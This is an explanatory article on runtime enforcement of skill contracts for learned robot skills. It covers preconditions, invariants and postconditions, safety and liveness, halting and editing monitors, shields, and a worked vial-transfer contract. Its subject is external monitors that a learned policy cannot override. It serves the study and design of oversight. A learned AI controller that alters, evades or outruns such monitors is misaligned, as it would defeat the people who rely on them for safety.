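# Runtime enforcement of skill contracts for learned robot skills

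## What is a skill contract, and why is it checked by a separate monitor?

Runtime enforcement of skill contracts is a way to keep a robot within stated limits when nobody can fully check the software that moves it in advance. A robot skill is a named unit of behaviour, such as "transfer vial", that a planner can call with arguments, much as a program calls a function. A learned skill's motions come from a trained model rather than hand-written control code. The model is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. A skill contract is a machine-readable statement of what must hold before the skill starts, while it runs, and when it reports success. A safety monitor, which is separate from the learned skill, checks the robot's estimated state against the contract and can block, change or replace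 the skill's actions.

The running example is a laboratory arm that moves a capped vial from one fixture to another. It comes from *Physical AI*, a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) that works out a sample contract for the task. A planner sends the request "transfer vial A to slot B", and the arm grips, lifts, carries, lowers and releases the vial. The transfer can fail because slot B already holds another vial, because the grip slips on the way, or because the arm completes its whole motion but leaves the vial standing beside the slot.

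### Skills, programmed and learned

The standard formal definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an *option* as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. A planner may start the option only in a state that belongs to the initiation set I. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the world moves to a new state, and the option either ends, with the probability that the termination condition β assigns to that state, or continues with another action.

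A skill can end without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe an arm routine that terminates when the joints reach their target within some tolerance, or when an unexpected event has moved the arm outside the states its policy covers. A planner that receives only the termination signal cannot distinguish these cases, so a contract needs a separate test of success. A β that depends only on the current state also cannot enforce a time limit, because it has no access to how long the skill has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore allowed options whose termination depends on everything that has happened since the option started.

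Without a termination condition β, skills can reach a goal and then fail to hold it. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran four learned modules in simulation, switching between them by step count instead of a termination condition. Of the episodes that reached the goal configuration, only 2.3% still held it at the last step, against 73.4% for a single policy with the same training budget. Restoring the termination condition raised the modules' figure on every random seed. The four modules were really whole-task policies under different labels, so the gap is evidence against switching by step count, not against dividing work into skills.

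By definition, an option can contain either hand-written code or a neural network, but the difference matters greatly to anyone who has to trust the skill. An engineer can open a programmed transfer routine, find the line that opens the gripper and read the condition in front of it, but a VLA has no such line. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that nobody can completely specify or analyse such behaviour at the level of the model, so the engineering effort should go into explicit boundaries around it.

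Retraining adds to the problem. As Qin and colleagues put it, "a retrained skill carries no changelog", and engineers have to judge the new version statistically, from trial episodes. Retraining can also change behavior that no one was working on. *VLA-Retain* (2026) tuned robot policies to handle either changed camera views or sensor noise, then tested them on other disturbances. Every camera-tuned model and four of the five noise-tuned ones got worse on at least one disturbance outside their tuning, even after a correction for changes on the undisturbed tasks. Training on a broad mixture gave higher overall gains, but every model still got worse somewhere. *RECALL* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which fine-tuning only on newly collected recovery data made performance on earlier tasks collapse. Mixing the old data back in prevented this. A laboratory that updates its arm to handle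 a new type of cap could therefore change how the arm lowers the old vials, and nothing in the new weights file would show it.

### Preconditions, postconditions, invariants

The form of a skill contract is older than robot learning. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for stating what a piece of program does, now usually written {P} S {Q}. If the precondition P is true before the program S starts, the postcondition Q will be true when S completes. For the vial:

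{vial A in source, slot B empty, gripper empty} transfer(A, B) {vial A in slot B, source empty, gripper empty}

Hoare's rule of composition combines {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} into {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}. Contracts are useful to a planner because they can be chained in this way. For example, a skill that uncaps the vial can follow the transfer if the transfer's postcondition guarantees everything required for uncapping.

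A triple leaves open whether S ever finishes. One of Hoare's own examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. If y is zero the loop runs forever, and the triple still holds, since it describes only the result of a run that ends. An arm that hovers over slot B all afternoon likewise breaks no postcondition, which is why robot contracts often add time limits. (The theory of monitoring treats "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens" as different kinds of requirement.)

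A triple also constrains only the states before and after execution, so an arm could knock over a neighbouring rack on the way and still satisfy Q. The third part of a skill contract, the invariant, covers the time in between, with conditions such as a force limit or a boundary around the workspace. In programming, an invariant in Hoare's rule for loops has to be true after each pass through the loop, and a class invariant in object-oriented programming has to be true only between calls. A robot invariant must hold throughout execution, because a force limit that applied only between calls would not limit the force while the arm was moving.

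Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used such conditions to assign responsibility. Meyer's example is a courier in Paris. The customer provides a parcel of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is heavier, the courier has no obligation to the customer. In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Eiffel Software's tutorial for Eiffel, the programming language built on these ideas, also attributes a broken invariant to the routine. So if the planner requests a transfer into an occupied slot, the planner is at fault. If the arm exceeds its force limit or leaves the vial beside the slot, the skill is at fault.

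This scheme doesn't fit robots well, because Eiffel Software limits contracts to the relation between two software modules and excludes external devices, while a robot's contract is mostly about things outside the software. If a technician nudges the rack just after the precondition check, the precondition may no longer hold, even though neither the planner nor the skill has a bug. Meyer noticed a version of this problem in parallel computing, where a caller can check that a queue has room and find it full a moment later. He also treated checking contracts during execution mainly as a debugging aid, which developers could switch off. The check is more urgent on a robot, because the arm may be holding something when the check fails, and the robot has to do something next.

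Under one of Meyer's rules, a routine that replaces another must accept every case the original accepted and guarantee at least as much. This is also a fair definition of a safe update when a skill is retrained, but it is hard to show that the new weights meet it.

### Why the check moves to run time

Hoare's method rests on the premise that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A neural policy has a text of sorts, its weights, and researchers do try to prove things about networks. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, set out the usual formulation. Given a network N, a precondition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes *bad* outputs, a verifier asks whether

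∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

If no such x exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that satisfies P. The problem is NP-complete, so the computation required can grow very rapidly with network size, and existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern VLA. Corsi and colleagues verify a part of their system that has two layers of 32 units. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) likewise gives the amount of computation needed for proof as the reason for monitoring neural controllers while they run.

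Besides the problem of size, someone writing P and Q for a VLA would have to specify which arrangements of pixels count as "slot B is empty". A proof about the network's outputs also would not by itself establish that the fingers hold a wet vial.

Testing gives another kind of evidence, but it accumulates slowly. According to *Physical AI*, twenty trials with no failures still leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 14% on the probability of failure, a rate few laboratories would accept for broken vials.

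Engineers therefore keep the triple but check it at runtime instead of proving it. The check tests P before the skill starts, the invariants while it runs and Q at the end. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof, because it covers only the run in progress and not every run that starts in P, but it does not depend on understanding the weights. Corsi and colleagues object to relying on runtime checks alone, because without some proof before deployment, nobody knows how often the policy will need correcting or how much the corrections will reduce performance. They would verify what they can and use runtime intervention for the rest. Others would train the policy to be safe, which may reduce violations but does not certify their absence.

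### What "separate" means

The basic arrangement predates VLAs. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues use as the lowest layer of their design, a high-performance learned controller drives the machine, a monitor watches it, and a verified safe controller can take over. The names vary (safety kernel, guard, shield, governance layer), and so do the parts. Among the recent systems that *ADF-EA* (2026) compares, one gates each call with Hoare-style conditions, another halts when an invariant fails, and a third falls back to a safe controller.

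A separate monitor runs outside the policy, so changing the policy's weights does not change the limits the monitor enforces. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot architecture in which the planning agent never operates the actuators directly, and every action passes through a runtime layer that applies its own rules. A skill package may declare which sensors and motors it needs, but the declaration does not authorize it to use them.

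The monitor also needs its own estimate of the state. If it used the policy's estimate that the gripper holds the vial, one perception error would make both wrong. Separate estimates may be only partly independent. *Physical AI* warns that several estimates can agree and still be wrong if they share a bad calibration. A touch sensor in the gripper therefore provides a more independent check on a camera than a second program reading the same camera.

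Finally, neither the policy nor the planner may alter or overrule the monitor. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), SafeGate's monitor rejects every later action in a task once a check fails. *Physical AI* proposes a lease, a permission to issue commands that expires at a deadline. Only a completed monitoring cycle with valid evidence can renew the lease, so the policy cannot extend it by producing new output. If the monitor crashes or stalls, the lease runs out and the arm goes to its fallback. A power failure or operating-system crash can still stop both the policy and the monitor if they share a computer, so the monograph also describes a protection path that may use separate hardware to inhibit the motors.

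### From planner to motor

A command passes through layers that work at very different speeds. The rates below are orders of magnitude and vary between robots.

| Layer | What it passes on | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A skill name with arguments | One call every few seconds or minutes |
| Learned skill | Target positions or movements, often several steps at once | A few to some tens of outputs per second |
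| Monitor | Actions that satisfy the contract, or a fallback | About once per second for judgements of task progress; up to every control cycle for numerical limits |
| Motor controller | Currents or torques | Around 1,000 cycles per second on many research arms |

The monitor has two rates because some checks take much longer than others. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, the monitor compares three current camera views with the same views from the start of the skill about once per second. This is fast enough to notice that a task has stalled, but a vial that slips from 20 centimetres above the bench lands in about 0.2 seconds, so it can fall and land between two checks. Simple rules are much faster to check. Qin and colleagues measured less than 0.01 milliseconds for each permission check in AEROS, under a hundredth of a one-millisecond control cycle, although those rules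 concerned requests for skills, not contact forces.

The slow layers must not hold up the fast ones. *Physical AI* describes a local controller that executes a short buffer of approved movements while the learned policy computes the next batch. The new batch has to pass its checks before the current one expires. The controller discards any batch that arrives too late.

### One call, start to finish

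The planner requests the transfer of vial A to slot B. At admission, the monitor tests the preconditions, including the vial's identity, whether the slot is empty, and the age of the position estimate. Each test is a predicate, which in this design returns true, false or unknown. An unknown result leads to another observation or a refusal. If all the preconditions hold, the system reserves the arm and the slot, and the lease begins.

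During execution, the monitor checks the learned skill's proposed movements against the limits on speed, force and workspace before they reach the motor controller. It also keeps checking the conditions it verified at the start, because a grasp that was good at the source fixture can fail halfway across the bench, and another device can move into the reserved space.

The skill then reports that it has finished. In *Physical AI*'s contract, reaching the target pose counts only as progress. The task is complete only when the gripper has released the vial and withdrawn, and sensors show that vial A is in slot B, the source is empty and nothing is left in the gripper. *FRAMES* similarly counts a skill as successful only after it has ended and the monitor has confirmed the final state.

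If a check fails during the transfer, the fallback takes over, and its correct action depends on what the arm is doing. Cutting power to a gripper that holds a vial may drop the vial, so it can be safer to brake the joints and keep gripping with limited force. Sometimes the only failure is a missing message, as when the vial reaches slot B but the connection breaks before the report gets through. An immediate retry could then close the gripper on an empty fixture or pick up a second vial, so the system has to inspect both fixtures before it moves anything.

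## What can a monitor enforce in principle?

A monitor can refuse to start the vial transfer or block a movement on the way, but it cannot make the vial end up in slot B. Computer scientists worked out these limits mainly for programs that open files and send messages. Their theory represents an execution as a trace, the sequence of states and actions it produces, and a requirement as the set of traces it allows. The monitor receives the trace one step at a time and has to respond before later steps have happened.

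A monitor that watches a single execution can't enforce some sensible requirements, such as a limit on the failure rate. A laboratory may want its arm to break fewer than one vial in a thousand transfers, but no single transfer meets or violates that requirement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce only *properties*, which he defines as requirements that each execution meets or fails on its own. Failure rates therefore have to be checked by testing.

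### Safety and liveness

A safety property says that nothing bad ever happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define it formally. A property P is a safety property if

∀σ : ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ : ∀τ ≽ σ′ : ¬P(τ).

Here σ is any trace, σ′ is a finite beginning of it (a *prefix*), and τ is any continuation of σ′. Every trace that breaks the property does so at some definite point, and nothing later can repair it. If the contract limits contact force to 15 newtons and the arm presses with 20, gentle handling for the rest of the transfer doesn't undo the violation.

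A liveness property says that something good happens at some point:

∀ finite σ : ∃τ ≽ σ : P(τ).

A liveness property is one that some continuation can still satisfy, whatever has happened so far. "The skill eventually finishes" is a liveness property, because an arm that has hovered over the slot for an hour could still lower the vial in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

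Most requirements in a skill contract are safety properties. A precondition forbids starting in the wrong state, and an invariant forbids certain states during execution. A postcondition in Hoare's sense is also a safety property, because it is violated when the skill ends in a state where Q is false. Only the requirement that the skill eventually ends is a liveness property. A time limit makes this a safety property too, because "the skill ends within 30 seconds" is definitely violated if the skill is still running at 30 seconds.

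### Three verdicts

Halfway across the bench, has the arm satisfied its contract? It has broken nothing yet, but it might. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two truth values mislead here, and define three by looking at the possible continuations of the prefix seen so far:

- *violated*, if no continuation satisfies the property;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation does;
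- *undecided* otherwise.

The rule "the gripper does not open until the vial is seated in a fixture" is permanently violated if the gripper opens in mid-air. Once the vial is seated, the rule is satisfied, whatever the gripper does next. Until one of these happens, it is undecided. Bauer and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic (a notation for statements about "always", "until" and "eventually") and translate them into state machines that give a definite verdict at the earliest possible step. For a standard collection of specifications, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions, so checking takes little computation.

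While a trace may continue, some rules can get only one definite verdict, and others can get none. A monitor can detect a violation of "the force always stays below 15 newtons" but can't confirm that the rule is satisfied. The reverse is true of "the skill eventually finishes". "Every request eventually gets an answer" can get neither verdict, because a new request can always arrive and an old one can still be answered. Contracts for single calls largely avoid this problem. The force limit, for example, applies only until the call ends, so the monitor can then give a definite verdict.

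A monitor can return *undecided* even with perfect sensors, because the verdict may depend on what happens next. A predicate, by contrast, returns *unknown* when poor sensing leaves doubt about what has already happened, such as when a camera cannot see the slot. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) handle both kinds of doubt by having the monitor report a definite verdict only if that verdict holds in every execution compatible with its observations.

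Two of Bollig's small examples apply to robots. In one, an error always leads to a visible signal, but the signal may take arbitrarily long to appear. In the other, faulty and fault-free executions look the same forever. A hairline crack in the vial could fit either example, depending on whether it ever leaks where a sensor can detect it. A monitor that detects the leak ten minutes after it starts is correct, but too late to prevent it. Enforcement is more demanding than detection because it needs evidence before the bad event.

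### A numerical margin

A verdict gives no warning either. It is the same at 2 newtons as at 14.9. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, extends temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously in time. Later work added a number, usually called robustness, that measures how far a signal is from changing the verdict. For the force limit at time t, with measured force f(t), the margin is

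ρ(t) = 15 − f(t).

The margin of an "always" formula is the smallest margin over its time interval, and the margin of an "eventually" formula is the largest. Joining two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, while "or" gives the larger. If the force readings during a lift are 4, 9, 12 and 7 newtons, the margins for "below 15" are 11, 6, 3 and 8, so the margin for "always below 15" is 3. A positive result means the readings satisfy the formula, and a negative one means they violate it.

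The margin helps with imperfect sensors. If the force sensor is never wrong by more than 2 newtons, a margin of 3 newtons still shows that the true force stayed within the limit. It also shows a trend, since the margin of an "always" rule can shrink but never grow during a call. Margins in different units, such as 3 newtons and 0.02 metres, can be compared only on a common scale, and the choice of scale decides which limit dominates. A margin in newtons also doesn't measure how much time is left before a violation. Against a rigid fixture, the last 3 newtons may disappear within a few control cycles.

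### Monitors that can only halt

The simplest way to act on a verdict is to stop the program. Schneider describes such a monitor as a *security automaton*, a state machine that runs alongside the program and receives each step just before the program takes it. The monitor lets the program proceed if the automaton has a transition for the step, and otherwise terminates the program. Schneider's example prohibits sending messages after reading a file and needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", with no transition for sending in the second. A robot version could have the states "vial supported" and "vial lifted", with no transition for opening the gripper while the vial is lifted.

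Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It has no access to the program's future steps, so it cannot let a bad prefix pass even if later steps could correct it, because the program might stop before taking them. It must also reject a bad trace after finitely many steps, but any finite prefix can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property. Schneider credits Rushby with reaching the same conclusion informally in 1989, for safety kernels. Ligatti and colleagues, who call these monitors *truncation automata*, showed that if they must leave every valid trace unchanged, they can enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check on each finite trace and that the empty trace satisfies.

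The condition about the empty trace means that doing nothing has to be acceptable. It usually is for a program that has not yet sent a message. But a robot that halts in mid-task still has momentum and may be holding a vial, so "halt" in the theory corresponds to a physical manoeuvre, and someone has to show separately that this manoeuvre is safe.

Schneider shows that several halting monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their properties, so one team can build the force monitor and another the workspace monitor. Monitors that change actions don't guarantee this in general, because one monitor's correction may break another's rule.

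### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that never lets the arm move would enforce every limit in the contract. To rule out such solutions, the theory asks for two things. Let σ be the trace that the skill would produce alone and τ the trace that results with the monitor in place. Ligatti and colleagues require:

- *soundness*: P(τ), so the resulting trace always satisfies the property;
- *transparency*: P(σ) ⇒ σ ≅ τ, so if the skill's own trace was already valid, the monitor leaves it equivalent.

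A monitor that never lets the arm move is sound but not transparent. A program that only writes a log is transparent because it doesn't change the robot's actions, but for the same reason it isn't sound. The designer has to decide which executions count as equivalent under ≅. Following the same path half a second later is probably equivalent when carrying a capped vial, but not when pouring into one.

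A transparent monitor can still make false stops. Transparency protects only behaviour that satisfies the *written* property, so if a contract limits force to 15 newtons when 25 would have been harmless, the monitor will stop acceptable behaviour. The definition also assumes that the monitor sees the true trace, but a real monitor works from estimates. Designers of physical systems often give up some transparency on purpose. If an arm needs time to brake, its monitor has to intervene before the arm reaches the limit, and some of the movements it interrupts would have stayed within the limit.

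### Monitors that edit

Halting can itself cause a violation. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, consider a program that acquires a resource, uses it twice and releases it, under a new rule that allows only one use. A monitor that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked. A gripper is such a resource, and halting the skill leaves the vial in it.

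They therefore gave monitors more ways to respond. A *suppression automaton* can drop an action and let the program continue, so it can block the second use and still allow the release. An *insertion automaton* can add actions, such as a release when a time limit expires. An *edit automaton* can do both.

Even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program can produce any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass valid actions on immediately. It can enforce more if designers know more about the possible traces, such as that each one ends in a stop or timeout signal. It can also enforce more if it may delay actions. In the later paper by Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor holds back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, and releases them once they form a valid sequence. For example, a shop's monitor could hold back "take apples"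 until "pay" arrives. This method enforces every safety property that meets the conditions above, and some liveness properties.

A monitor can rarely hold back a robot's actions until it has checked the whole sequence. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail and then wait for the reply, because the reply depends on the e-mail having been sent. A learned skill has the same problem at almost every step. It chooses its next movement from a camera image that shows the result of the last one, and if the monitor holds the last movement back, the image shows an arm that hasn't moved. The monitor can check a short batch of proposed movements before releasing them, but it cannot wait for the skill to propose every movement in the transfer before releasing any.

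Suppressing and inserting single commands works better on physical machines. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put edit automata between industrial controllers and the equipment they operate. The automaton drops incorrect commands and issues correct ones when a compromised controller fails to. It runs on a physically separate device without internet or USB access, and engineers upgrade the controller without changing that device. They tested the approach on a simulated water-treatment system with five kinds of malware.

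Lanotte and colleagues also require that the monitor introduce no deadlock, a condition that soundness and transparency do not cover. A learned skill could easily cause one. If the monitor blocks a movement and the scene stays the same, the skill may output the same movement again, and this can repeat until the call times out.

### Shields

Some systems, such as traffic lights, cannot wait or stop. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes monitors for these *reactive* systems, which receive an input and must produce an output at every step. The monitor, called a *shield*, reads both the input and the output. If the output would break a rule, the shield replaces it in the same step, changing as little as possible.

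Their example is a junction between a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The shield can enforce the first two rules with a fixed table of corrections, but the third requires memory. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly outputs green for both. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot tell which of the two was the intended output. It therefore tracks both possibilities and assumes a second error only when a later output fits neither.

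Software builds a shield by solving a *safety game*. In each round, the environment picks an input and then the system picks an output. The environment wins if play reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield's corrections keep play inside this region.

In a toy game, an arm must be still whenever a hand is in the slot area, and it needs one round to stop. If a hand can enter in any round, it may enter while the arm is moving and has no time to brake. Every state in which the arm moves is therefore outside the winning region, and the only safe strategy is never to move. Adding a light curtain that a hand must cross one round before it reaches the slots gives the arm time to brake, so moving is safe as long as nothing has crossed the curtain. The rule becomes enforceable because of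 this extra warning, and the distance a real arm needs to stop determines where the curtain has to go.

When some future inputs would make a violation by the controller unavoidable, the shield of Bloem and colleagues may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps. If a second error occurs during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its outputs close to the controller's. Software builds the shield from the rules alone, so the same shield works for any controller, including a retrained one. However, the method assumes a finite model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, so forces and speeds need other techniques.

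### When the monitor controls only some events

Schneider noticed that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the program. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

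Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks and failures. Two of their rules show the difference:

- After a failure, no login may occur for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

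A monitor can enforce the first by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce the second, because it cannot prevent ticks. After a request and three ticks, the trace is still valid, so the monitor has to accept it, but a fourth tick makes it invalid. In general, a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if no valid trace can become invalid through only-observable actions alone. For rules that a finite-state machine can express, a program can decide whether this holds, although it may need a lot of computation.

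*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) refines the division into four kinds of action. The examples here are for the vial arm.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor add it? | Can the monitor block it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | A command to close the gripper |
| Insertable | Yes | No | A stop by the arm's built-in protection, which the monitor can trigger but not cancel |
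| Suppressible | No | Yes | The skill's next learned movement, which the monitor has no means of producing itself |
| Only observable | No | No | A person stepping forward, a vial slipping, a clock tick |

The last row limits what a contract can reasonably say about people. "No person comes within half a metre of the arm" is unenforceable, because a person can violate it by walking up to the arm. "The arm starts no new movement while a person is within half a metre" concerns only the arm's actions, so a monitor can enforce it if it detects the person reliably. "The arm stops within half a second of a person's arrival" sets a deadline, so halting the skill's program isn't enough. The monitor has to be able to insert a braking command, and the brakes have to stop the arm in time.

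Designers can also change the row an event belongs to. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) studies systems whose inputs come from an environment that the monitor controls only partly. Some earlier work attaches a second monitor to the environment, which solves the problem where possible, but the environment is often inaccessible. In a laboratory, a locked door around the arm serves the same purpose. It makes entry an event that the safety system can block, but it also prevents people from working beside the robot.

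### What this means for the parts of a contract

A precondition is the easiest part of a skill contract to enforce, because starting the skill is a controllable action and the monitor can refuse the call. If a condition has to stay true after the skill starts, the monitor must treat it as an invariant.

A monitor can enforce an invariant only if it can act before the violation and the environment cannot cause the violation alone. A workspace boundary often meets both conditions, since the arm leaves the workspace only through its own movements, and the monitor can check each movement before the arm makes it. A limit on measured force often doesn't, because the sensor detects excessive force only once the limit has been exceeded. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes enforcement, which prevents bad behaviour, from *runtime adaptation*,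 which lets it occur and then limits the consequences. A retreat after excessive force is adaptation. It may well prevent injury or breakage, but the invariant has already been violated. Engineers can get closer to enforcement by setting the monitor's threshold well below the real limit.

Whether a monitor can enforce a postcondition depends on how it is worded. If the sensors are right, a monitor can enforce "The skill reports success only if the vial is in slot B" by withholding the report. It cannot enforce "The vial is in slot B at the end", because blocking actions does not put the vial there. A monitor might insert a second attempt, but that attempt is another skill and can also fail.

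A timeout has a similar limit. It replaces "the skill eventually finishes" with the safety property "the call ends within 30 seconds". Halting the arm doesn't satisfy this property by itself, because the call stays open and the planner keeps waiting. The monitor has to insert the ending by closing the call as failed and starting the fallback. The planner then gets a result on time, but that result may be a failure.

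### One call as an automaton

All of this fits into a state machine for one transfer, with five states: idle, admitted, running, verified and failed. The limits of 15 newtons and 30 seconds are illustrative.

| State | Event | Monitor's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Call arrives, all preconditions true | Reserve arm and slot, start the clock | Admitted |
| Idle | Call arrives, a precondition false or unknown | Refuse the call | Idle |
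| Admitted | Skill proposes a permitted first movement, preconditions still true | Pass it on | Running |
| Admitted | A precondition no longer holds | Cancel before the arm moves | Failed |
| Running | Proposed movement within limits | Pass it on | Running |
| Admitted or running | Proposed movement outside limits | Block it, start the fallback | Failed |
| Running | Measured force above 15 N | Record a violation, start the fallback | Failed |
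| Admitted or running | Clock reaches 30 s | Close the call, start the fallback | Failed |
| Running | Skill has reported success, postcondition true | Pass the report on | Verified |
| Running | Skill has reported success, postcondition unknown | Hold the report, observe again | Running |
| Running | Skill has reported success, postcondition false | Discard the report, start the fallback | Failed |

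A call ends when the machine reaches the verified or failed state, and the next call starts a fresh copy of the machine. The fallback also moves the arm, so it needs its own limits.

In a good run, the call arrives at 0 seconds with slot B empty and vial A in its source fixture, and the state machine moves to admitted. It moves to running when the skill makes its first movement. The highest force during the lift is 9 newtons, which leaves a margin of 6 newtons, and the verdict on the force limit is still undecided. At 14 seconds the skill reports success, but the arm blocks the camera's view of the slot. The postcondition is therefore unknown, so the monitor holds the report. A second later the arm has withdrawn, the camera shows vial A in slot B, and the other sensors' readings are consistent with this. The state machine moves to verified, the planner receives the report, and the verdict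 on the force limit becomes satisfied.

A bad run can have the same forces and movements as a good one for the first 14 seconds but leave the vial standing beside the slot. The postcondition is then false when the arm withdraws, so the monitor discards the success report and moves to the failed state. This prevents the planner from starting the uncapping skill on an empty slot. The monitor has enforced the contract's rule about reports, but the vial is still in the wrong place.

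Suppose instead that a technician bumps the arm at 8 seconds and the sensor reads 18 newtons. The machine moves to the failed state at once, but the force limit has already been violated, and no other set of transitions could have prevented it. On an open bench, the contract can limit the force that the arm's own commands produce, but it cannot guarantee that the sensor will never read more than 15 newtons.

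## How is a skill contract written, and who writes it?

The state machine for the vial transfer depends on conditions such as "all preconditions true". An engineer usually writes the contract for each skill by hand, deciding what the preconditions are, which sensor tests each one, and how old a camera image may be when the arm relies on it. In some recent systems, a language model drafts the contract from a safety manual or a task description.

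### The vial contract in full

The monograph that supplies the vial example divides its contract into seven fields. The limits are written as symbols because each laboratory has to set the values for its own robot, payload and procedure.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | Request number, vial identity, source and destination fixtures, pose of the vial and its coordinate frame, calibration version, payload class, maximum duration |
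| Preconditions | Confirmed identity of the vial and its presence in the source, empty destination, recent pose, compatible gripper and payload, controller ready, valid safety interlocks |
| Resources | Sole control of the arm and gripper, and a reservation of the destination slot and the space the arm moves through |
| Timing | A limit for the whole task, a timeout for each phase, and an expiry time for every command |
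| Progress | Current phase, controller status, signs of grasp or contact, age of the observations, time left on the lease |
| Completion evidence | Vial A in slot B, empty source and empty gripper, all observed after the arm has released the vial and withdrawn |
| Failure and recovery | Last verified state, or "outcome unknown" if no result arrives; the fallback; a new observation before any retry |

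Only the preconditions and the completion evidence correspond to Hoare's P and Q. Much of the rest of the contract deals with lost messages and changes to the bench. If the network delivers the same request twice, for example, the request number lets the system return the status of the first transfer instead of starting another. The resource field covers the case where the arm is free but the slot is not. The system then refuses the call and releases the arm, because otherwise two waiting calls could each hold a resource the other needs.

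The condition on the age of the pose has an exact form. Suppose the camera took its image at time t_s, the conversion between clocks may be wrong by up to ε, and the laboratory allows a maximum age a_max. A movement at time t may rely on that image only if

(t − t_s) + ε ≤ a_max.

With a limit of 500 milliseconds and a clock error of up to 20 milliseconds, the image is usable for 480 milliseconds. The condition applies at admission and again at each movement, so the first movement in a batch may pass and the last may fail.

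Written as predicates, the main conditions are:

- P: in(A, source) ∧ ¬occupied(B) ∧ recent(pose) ∧ fits(gripper, A) ∧ ready(controller) ∧ valid(interlocks)
- Q: in(A, B) ∧ empty(source) ∧ empty(gripper) ∧ withdrawn(arm)
- Time limit: t_end − t_start ≤ T_task

The monograph's contract has no force limit or workspace boundary among its fields. An illustrative invariant that adds both would be:

- I: for all t from t_start to t_end, |f(t)| ≤ 15 N ∧ x_min ≤ x(t) ≤ x_max, with the same bounds for y and z

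Here f is the measured contact force, and x, y and z give the position of the gripper.

Small differences in wording matter when a predicate can be unknown. If the camera cannot see slot B, occupied(B) is unknown, so P is not true and the call has to wait. If the programmer instead writes "refuse the call if occupied(B) is true", the hidden slot does not trigger a refusal and the arm moves.

A short name such as in(A, B) also hides engineering details such as the camera or barcode reader used, the tolerance in millimetres, and the rule for conflicting readings. Without the tolerance, nobody can say whether a skill meets the contract. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) use a contract for a simulated rover that defines arrival as being at the commanded coordinates (x, y), with no tolerance. In 47 runs, the rover stopped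 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average and 43 centimetres away in the worst case. The researchers judged the contract satisfied because they had configured the navigation software with a tolerance of 25 centimetres, although the worst run exceeded it. An error of 21 centimetres could easily put a vial in the wrong slot of a rack.

### Turning conditions into checks

The simplest way to run a contract is to have the software that starts each skill also evaluate the conditions. *SkiROS2* (Mayr, Rovida and Krueger, 2023) describes such a platform for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over named channels. The platform checks preconditions before a skill starts. It checks invariants, called "hold-conditions" in SkiROS2, at every tick, the periodic signal that drives execution. When the skill ends, the platform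 checks postconditions, and the skill fails if they do not hold, even if its code reported success.

In SkiROS2, the planner and the monitor use the same conditions. The planner builds its planning problem from them automatically, so an engineer who changes a precondition changes it for both. A skill's description is separate from its implementation, so a "pick" skill can have one implementation for each type of gripper. The platform's definition of a skill is broad enough to include learned components.

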